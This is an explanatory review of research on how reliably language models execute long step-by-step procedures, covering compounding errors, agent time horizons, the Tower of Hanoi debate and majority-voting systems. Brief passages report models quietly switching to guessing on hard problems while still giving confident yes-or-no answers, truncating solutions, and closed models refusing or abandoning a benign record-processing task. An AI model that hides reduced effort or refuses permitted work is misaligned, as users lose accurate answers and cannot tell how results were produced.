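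Neither formula fits the counting failures that Dai and Fan found. Accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the model's counting capacity. With q at 4, the attention formula predicts that this fall would take about two thirds of the length at which accuracy is 50%, and constant step accuracy predicts twice that length. Such an abrupt fall looks more like a method reaching its limit than a build-up of random slips.

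### Losing the place

Three studies from September 2026 tested longer tasks. The most careful, *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, tested seven open-weight models on long documents that had to be processed record by record. The models did tasks such as solving short sums, sorting lists of identifiers and rearranging tables, and a program checked every record exactly.

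As documents grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and output combined, average accuracy fell by 62.8% of its starting value. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 90.9% of records correct to 55.4%. Larger model size helped little at the longest length, where Qwen3.5-122B scored only three percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-35B.

Difficulty varied greatly by task. In the longest documents, DeepSeek got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table entries. Removing the record numbers cut the models' average accuracy by about two thirds on sorting and on looking up words. The models often still sorted their lists correctly but filled them with the wrong identifiers, because they had lost track of their position in the document. The scoring exaggerates this problem, because skipping a single record in an unnumbered document throws off the count for every later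 one.

DeepSeek completed 41 of the 240 longest documents (17.1%) without error. Each document could contain hundreds or thousands of records. If every record had the same independent chance of being wrong, even the 96.1% accuracy on sums would have left almost no document error-free. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some of the documents.

The study is limited evidence about current systems. Willette and colleagues switched reasoning off, and they left out closed models because those often refused the task or stopped early. The records are also independent of each other, so the study tests whether a model can keep its place more than whether it can pass a result from one step to the next.

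*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a long procedure made of easy steps. The study asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to compute MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code. MD5 takes 64 rounds and, in the study's version, 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic correctly, but the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from call to call and rotate their order each round. A wrong digit at any point would make the final code wrong.

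On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code were correct, which corresponds to about one fatal error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs produced no code. If they count as failures, the success rate falls to 20%, or about one fatal error in 120 calls. That probably overstates the error rate, since some of those runs were abandoned during development. On another service, the same model finished only two runs, both wrong. The authors work for a company that builds agent tools, and they call the counts preliminary. The result shows that a model can carry exact information through 196 calls, but not how reliably it does so.

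Some of the errors followed a pattern that independent slips wouldn't produce. In seven failed long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47.

Pai and Xian also found that the model usually failed within the first 24 calls if the software deleted its earlier reasoning. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In the addition task, the model needed nothing from its earlier work except the last running total, whereas in MD5 it has to keep track of the round and the changing order of four numbers.

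*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), the weakest of the three studies, covers 10,664 runs of nine older models. It reports that pⁿ was the best of three candidate curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But it also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which contradicts the constant p that pⁿ assumes.

Its projections are wrong as well. Mittal predicts 42% success over eight steps from an average step accuracy of 61%, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The study also found that shortening the visible history made models worse, the opposite of Sinha and colleagues' result. Its raw scores are still of some use. In a task where each tool call revealed the next target, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time over two and four steps, 67% of the time over eight and 27% over sixteen. If p were constant, 67% over eight steps would imply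 82% over four and 45% over sixteen, so these scores also suggest a plateau followed by a steep fall.

### Minutes instead of steps

Most work doesn't come divided into countable steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

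Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that these results follow the compounding law, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The chance of failing in the next minute (the hazard rate) would stay constant, and the time horizon would be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is roughly consistent with the predicted third given the noise.

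Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave 0.4% success at 12 hours (Ord's figure of 6.25% is an arithmetic slip). Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

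In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis for agents too. It accepted a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard, which is the rate of failure at each point given success so far, is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is smaller. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k had hardly changed.

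A declining hazard doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces one. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Overall success is 72% at one hour. With a constant hazard, it would fall to under 4% at ten hours, but with the mixture it is 25%, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks.

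METR's results do contain such a mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. For most of these tasks, then, the outcome depended on the task, and chance slips decided only the rest.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, explains the failures without dividing tasks into steps. It gives the agent and the task ratings, as if they were chess players, and treats a longer task as a stronger opponent. The post argues that this explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose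 steadily beyond that, so a minute of human work is a poor proxy for a step.

METR's tasks also differ from a running total because an agent can often test its work and try again. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Success at such tasks is weak evidence that a model can carry out 10,000 unchecked steps.

The time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

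The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that exact work requires. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but half a minute under a declining hazard with k at 0.6. According to Ord, METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the declining-hazard curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

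## Does writing out the steps make execution reliable?

GPT-5, which carried out sums of more than 2,000 steps, and R1, which far outperformed V3, both write out their steps before answering. In theory, this should help because each written token lets the network run again and read back a result it has stored. But the theory only covers what a model with well-chosen weights could do with the extra text. Experiments are needed to show how effectively trained models use it, and much of the debate has been about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks.

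### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, researchers at Google trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, on tasks such as long addition and working out what a short program prints. A year later, another Google team found that large models would write out such steps, which the team called a chain of thought, without extra training if the prompt contained a few worked solutions. Others soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often worked without the solutions.

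These methods rely on models imitating how people lay out solutions, and good worked solutions are scarce. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because it needs only problems whose final answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned through reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought that can run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and corrections. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it even if the steps before the answer don't make sense.

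### A multiplication, line by line

Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 286, which is 99,242. If it answers directly, it has to write the leftmost 9 first. That digit is 6, from 3 × 2, plus a carry of 3 from the next column, which has a carry of its own from further right. The network therefore has to do much of the calculation before it writes anything. With written steps, the work might look like this:

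| Line | What the line makes easier | New error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 286 = 200 + 80 + 6 | Later lines can deal with one part at a time | Writing 8 instead of 80 |
| 347 × 6 = 2,082 | The network multiplies by a single digit | A slip such as 2,072, which later lines reuse |
| 347 × 80 = 27,760 | The first product is already in the text, so the network needn't hold it | Losing the final zero |
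| 347 × 200 = 69,400 | The same | Leaving this line out |
| 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842 | The network adds two numbers instead of three | Copying a number from the wrong line |
| 29,842 + 69,400 = 99,242 | Only one addition remains | A wrong carry |

If the model writes 2,072 in the second line and does everything else correctly, its final answer is 99,232. Writing out the steps replaces one hard calculation with six easier ones, but an error in any of them can make the final answer wrong.

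The model could also split the lines further, for example by working out 347 × 6 as 1,800 + 240 + 42. This helps only if the smaller steps are accurate enough to make up for their number. Six steps at 99% accuracy each give a correct answer 94% of the time. Splitting them into fifteen raises that to 98.5% if each step is 99.9% accurate, but lowers it to 86% if each is still 99% accurate.

### Apple's four puzzles

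The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. This requires moving the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

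In June 2025, a team at Apple that included some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
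- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better, even when the others got the same number of tokens for repeated attempts. On the largest, every model scored at or near zero, which the researchers called a collapse.

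Two further results made the paper famous. As puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but they began to write shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most models were far below their token limits. Length fell most steeply in OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers also put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

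Some of the collapse occurs because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move makes the share of puzzles solved fall steeply. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant accuracy of about 99.3% per move would produce that figure, along with 43% at seven disks, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten.

A steady error rate can't fully explain the failures, because the first mistake would then come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk tower, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 trips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

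### Replies and rejoinders

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came from the experiment's design. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen first objected that solutions to the larger puzzles exceed the models' output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Models also cut their answers short to save space. One wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Lawsen acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and attributed this to models poorly estimating the available output length.

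The second objection was plainly right. Apple had tested the models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple scored the models as failing them.

Lawsen then asked the models to write a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude, o3 and Gemini models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out, since a computer would run the program.

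In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than twelve disks. They pointed out that most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models reached their output limit. With its temperature set to zero, R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. Supplying the procedure for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, didn't help any more than it had for the Tower of Hanoi.

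They also rejected letting models answer with programs. They wrote that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. This comparison fits a test of understanding better than it fits their own experiment, because a student who can write down a correct general procedure but makes a mistake somewhere in 255 moves has understood the method and executed it poorly.

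Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail because their answers get too long. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with a new request for each stage to keep each answer short. It still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

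On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat but did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The large puzzle has an easy routine in which one pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but can't break any rule, because no pair ever splits up. The small puzzles require searching for one of the few sequences that work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, as Lawsen had also argued.

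Raju and Netrapalli removed the need for planning in the Tower of Hanoi by supplying a rule for every move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the ten disks in random order to rule out a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, but along the same curve as in their other tasks, so they attribute the fall to accumulating small errors and not to a failure of reasoning. This fits Apple's finding that supplying the procedure doesn't help, since the models weren't failing for lack of it.

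### Reruns on newer models

In March 2026, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, both affiliated with Apple) repeated two of the puzzles with o4-mini, GPT-5.2, a Qwen3 model and DeepSeek V3.1. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the best strategy and asked for each move and the resulting position. The models generally did best when each request contained only the current position and asked for a single move. A long written record therefore often hurt performance, at least in puzzles where the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move.

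GPT-5.2 was an exception in Checker Jumping. It did better on larger puzzles when it made as many moves as it could and then restarted from where it had stopped. After one correct move, its next moves were more likely to be correct, so it could get past positions where it failed if it had to start from them.

o4-mini's errors were distributed very differently in the two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, its error rate was at most 8% at any step. In Checker Jumping with twelve or more checkers of each colour, it got nearly every move right but failed more than half the time at a few positions. When it was asked for one move per request, it solved 14% of puzzles with eleven checkers of each colour and none with twelve. Other models had trouble at largely different positions, so the positions weren't hard in themselves.

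A broader but less informative rerun, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles. Only Gemini and DeepSeek avoided collapse at the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there but did best on logical formulas, where it still had a perfect score at level six.

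Utsho and colleagues show that newer models still fail on larger puzzles, and that skill at one puzzle doesn't carry over reliably to another. They take sudden drops in accuracy as a sign that models rely on rough heuristics, since the accuracy of real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually. But their paper also gives the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a sudden drop in the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the algorithm and makes occasional mistakes. They also count answers in the wrong format as failures.

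### Ninety-five lines of arithmetic

Puzzles mix planning, rules and memory. In May 2026, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested execution with plain arithmetic. Each prompt contained two numbers and a list of steps, such as:

- S₃ = S₁ + S₂
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄

Starting from 6 and 2, the steps give 8, 6, 3, 24 and 18, and the model should return 18. The researchers generated 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

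The study tested 15 models with downloadable weights and no commercial frontier models. The three largest were Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The others had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters: three small models trained on R1's output, Qwen3 4B and 14B, Olmo 3 7B, OpenThinker2 7B, Nemotron 3 Nano, Sarvam-30B, and three from Mistral (Mistral 7B, Ministral 3 14B and Magistral Small).

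Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where some results exceeded 10¹⁹⁰. The average combines easy and hard problems, and strong and weak models, which probably explains why it didn't fall more steeply as the number of steps grew. If every step carried the same risk of error, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would mean practically zero at 95.

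Panda and colleagues found several types of failure:

- Many models gave no readable answer. The share of replies containing one fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy.
- Models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For Qwen3 4B, the share of replies with the right number of steps fell by 54 points.
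- Some answered too early. gpt-oss-120b often gave a result without writing the intermediate values.
- Models almost never replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Counting any answer in the reply, instead of only the first, raised accuracy by 0.03 points. This leaves out corrections made before the first answer.

The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which Google has warned can cause looping in its own reasoning models, so this setting may have caused some of the missing answers. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back. That comparison may be confounded, because only procedures with mixed operations allowed this, and mixing operations was associated with a 22-point drop.

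### Less effort on harder problems

One innocent explanation for the shrinking chains of thought in Apple's experiment is that the models were avoiding very long answers. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, instead used a task whose answer is only yes or no. The prompt contains a grammar, a list of replacement rules, and a string of symbols. The model must decide whether the rules can produce the string. For example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F each become one fixed symbol. That grammar produces only one string, which has four symbols, and swapping the first two gives a string it can't produce.

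The test used grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols. Standard methods take work that grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work. A model that applied such a method would have to write much more for longer strings.

In tests from April and May 2025, the models' token use peaked at around 10% of the limit and then fell as strings got longer. The best model, o3, got 70.4% right overall and o4-mini got 59.2%, where guessing would get 50%. On the largest grammars, all the models were close to chance.

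Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the chains of thought of three GPT-4.1 models by whether the model applied the rules or guessed from superficial features. The switch to guessing, which the researchers call "quiet quitting", came at about the length where token use peaked. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the switch in these two models is inferred from their token counts and falling accuracy.

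Stopping early is partly sensible, because for 500 rules and 50 symbols the standard method can take millions of small checks, more than any model could write out. But a model that stops at a tenth of its output limit still has space to continue. A user who receives only "yes" or "no" also can't tell whether the model derived the answer or guessed.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses Apple's critique alongside the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two are easier to reconcile if finding an argument is a different skill from executing a thousand near-identical moves. That distinction doesn't answer the essay's larger question of what the models are doing when they write a chain of thought.

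A model's written steps can fail to match its answer, as they did in Dziri and colleagues' multiplications and Dai and Fan's counting test. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, Claude often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

Text can help without containing any steps, as filler numbers did for some models in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication test. But filler can't replace real steps in general. Because filler is fixed in advance, the network processes all of it in parallel, through the same number of layers, and no result passes from one filler token to the next as text. A long sequential calculation needs written intermediate results that later steps can use.

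One way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to change one and let the model continue. If someone replaces 2,082 with 2,072 in the multiplication above and the model ends with 99,232, it used the changed line. If it still writes 99,242, it either noticed the error or got the answer some other way. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar experiment with wrong running totals, and large models often added the next number correctly to the written total. In such tasks the model calculates from the written value, so any mistake in that value affects the later steps.

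## Can repetition and voting remove the remaining errors?

A mistake that a model makes once in a hundred attempts is easy to catch by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Engineers of early computers used this idea because the parts were unreliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when it succeeds.

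His basic component takes three signals that should be identical and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. The component itself malfunctions with probability ε. If each signal is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the component fails 1% of the time and each incoming signal is wrong 5% of the time. Two or more signals are wrong only 0.7% of the time, so the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. A second round of voting, on three such outputs, reduces this to 1.1%. After that the error rate settles just above 1%, because each vote removes errors as fast as the components add them. If the component fails at least one time in six, the output is no better than a coin toss after enough rounds.

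The error rate can't fall below 1% here because the component that takes the vote is unreliable. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the question of who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann also had a design without this limit, which carried every signal on a large bundle of lines. In one of his examples, this design needed 60,000 times as many parts to cut the failure rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰. Language models avoid most of this duplication because an ordinary program can count their votes and practically never miscounts.

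### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Most of them work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It leaves out all earlier reasoning.
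2. The model writes the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning position to a new call, which makes the next move.

The strategy has two rules. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

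Discarding bad replies matters because they are often a sign of faulty reasoning. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three moves where the strategy allows only one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The program also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which partially checks the answer.

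To calculate how reliable the vote is, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The same holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

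p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The following table applies this to the whole puzzle, for a model with 99% step accuracy and for one with 99.78%.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote goes wrong, at 99% | Perfect run, at 99% | Perfect run, at 99.78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 99.998% |

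At 99% step accuracy, raising k by one makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so the procedure can be about 99 times as long for the same risk. The number of votes needed grows much more slowly, averaging 4.1 per move when k is 4.

The vote has to come after every move, or at least very often. At 99% step accuracy, a block of 100 moves is entirely correct only 37% of the time. A complete million-move solution would contain about 10,000 errors, so no two attempts would match and a vote between them could not produce a winner. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

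Before the full run, researchers tested several models on single moves and calculated the vote lead each would need for a 95% chance of a perfect solution.

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
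| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

Model size didn't reliably predict these error rates. The open model gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion parameters, made slightly fewer errors than Kimi K2, which has a trillion. The error rates didn't rise noticeably as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, since each call still required only one move.

"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model, on a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It set k to 3, meaning that an answer had to lead every alternative by three votes to be accepted. On its own, a model with GPT-4.1 mini's error rate would have an even chance of getting through about 315 moves without an error. With voting, GPT-4.1 mini made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

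### When the model prefers a wrong answer

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a June 2026 paper on coding theory, compares MAKER with the error-correcting codes that protect messages on noisy lines. The paper says the two are alike only in structure, because MAKER's votes are random samples, not checks that logically rule out wrong answers. The vote therefore favours the answer the model is most likely to give.

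If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes things worse. *DIANOIA* (2026) states that, in general, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right does worse with majority voting than without it. The same happens in a race between two answers. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer wins only 23% of races with a required lead of 3 votes, and 16% with a required lead of 4.

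When the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, because it only has to be the most common. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves how many samples are enough in that case. The number grows only logarithmically with the length of the procedure, but it grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one. For a million steps with only one possible wrong answer and a gap of 10 percentage points, about 3,400 samples per step are enough to keep the risk of any error below 5%. Fewer may be enough in practice, but halving the gap quadruples the number needed for the guarantee.

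Voting has one advantage on exact tasks, because all correct replies agree. *DIANOIA* found that voting among five samples added only two percentage points on a set of programming problems, where correct programs can be written in many ways and so split the vote.

### Errors that samples share

An average error rate doesn't show whether voting will work. If a model has a 1% chance of error on every move, voting makes it almost perfect. But voting doesn't help a model that always gets the same 1% of moves wrong and the rest right, even though its average error rate is the same.

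*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses this as a floor. With enough samples, a majority vote still fails on every question that the model gets wrong more than half the time, so the share of such questions is the lowest error rate that voting can reach. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the overlap by the correlation ρ between samples being right. The variance of the share of correct votes among N samples is

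p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

When the correlation ρ between samples is 0.1, the average of a hundred samples varies as much as the average of about nine independent ones, and no number of samples does better than ten independent ones.

Some systems assume this problem is absent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a later voting system, justifies this assumption by noting that the system uses different random seeds and that earlier studies found variation between samples. Different seeds do make the draws independent, but they don't change the probability of each answer. If the model has an 80% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, about 80% of the draws will give that answer, whatever the seeds.

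Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model repeats its errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It would have made about 22 errors in each run, and no move went wrong in both. If a quarter of the errors had recurred, five or six moves should have gone wrong twice. This is good evidence that most errors were independent, but the sample could easily have missed a move that the model always gets wrong, because it had only a 1% chance of including any particular move out of a million.

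At step 10,241 of the full run, the model needed 18 votes to reach a decision, far more than at any other step, and the right answer received at most ten of them. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. It then put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is illegal.

Luck probably helped here. Two of the wrong replies made the same illegal move but wrote disk 13 at opposite ends of the list, so the program counted them as different answers. If the right answer had a 50% chance at this step and each of these two had 25%, the vote could have gone wrong as often as one time in five, compared with the 1% risk that the formula gives for all million moves together. If the two wrong answers had matched, the right and wrong answers would have been equally likely to win. Meyerson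 and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that a misreading caused by one wording doesn't keep recurring.

Using several different models might also help, if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But these questions test knowledge, and models may have learned the same misconceptions. The vote also included weaker models. Voting across models looks more promising for Checker Jumping, where different models fail at largely different positions, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't try it.

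### Looking a few moves ahead

Checker Jumping is a harder test for voting than the Tower of Hanoi because o4-mini's errors on Checker Jumping are concentrated on a few moves. Pushkin and Abbé compared their own method, LEAD, with MAKER's voting rule, using a lead of 3 votes for the latter.

| Checkers of each colour | One sample per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
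| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped as long as the right answer was the most common one. With thirteen checkers of each colour, a wrong answer usually won o4-mini's vote at some step. Each call received only the latest position, so later calls could not detect the error.

LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight-move sequences, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts the remaining sequences' predictions for the disputed move.

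This works because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. In a puzzle with fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that move. Starting one move earlier raised this to 74%, and two moves earlier to 100%.

LEAD uses far more tokens than plain voting, though. With thirteen checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens for 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. LEAD also can't help when the first samples all agree on the same wrong move. With seventeen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's first samples agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first samples from 17 to 70. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the puzzles.

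A check that takes much less computation might have caught many of these errors. The models usually chose a correct move but then wrote the new position incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of identical ones. The same weakness makes them miscount repeated letters. The resulting board is the wrong length, so a program could reject it by counting the checkers, as MAKER's program rejects a position with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious replies would catch consistent errors, but they left that part of MAKER out of their comparison with voting. They also suggest numbering the checkers but haven't tested this.

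### Voting on the arithmetic of MD5

In both puzzles, a program tracked the position and prompted the model for one move at a time. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b had to track its own place and four numbers over 196 tool calls. The model has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.5 billion for each token.

In the version described earlier, ordinary code did the arithmetic. Pai and Xian also built a version in which a second copy of the model replaced every tool. The first copy, the driver, selected the next calculation. The program sent it to the second copy, the worker, three times and returned the majority answer to the driver.

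Even a small vote can make a large difference over 196 calls. A worker that is right 99% of the time would complete all of them without an error in 14% of runs. If its errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers to each call raises that to 94%. Pai and Xian describe the workers' accuracy with voting as high but give no figures, so it is unclear how close their runs came to 94%.

The workers' typical mistake was in sums that wrap around at 2³², as a clock wraps around at 12. A worker would add the numbers correctly but then subtract 2³² once instead of twice. Voting removed almost all of these errors.

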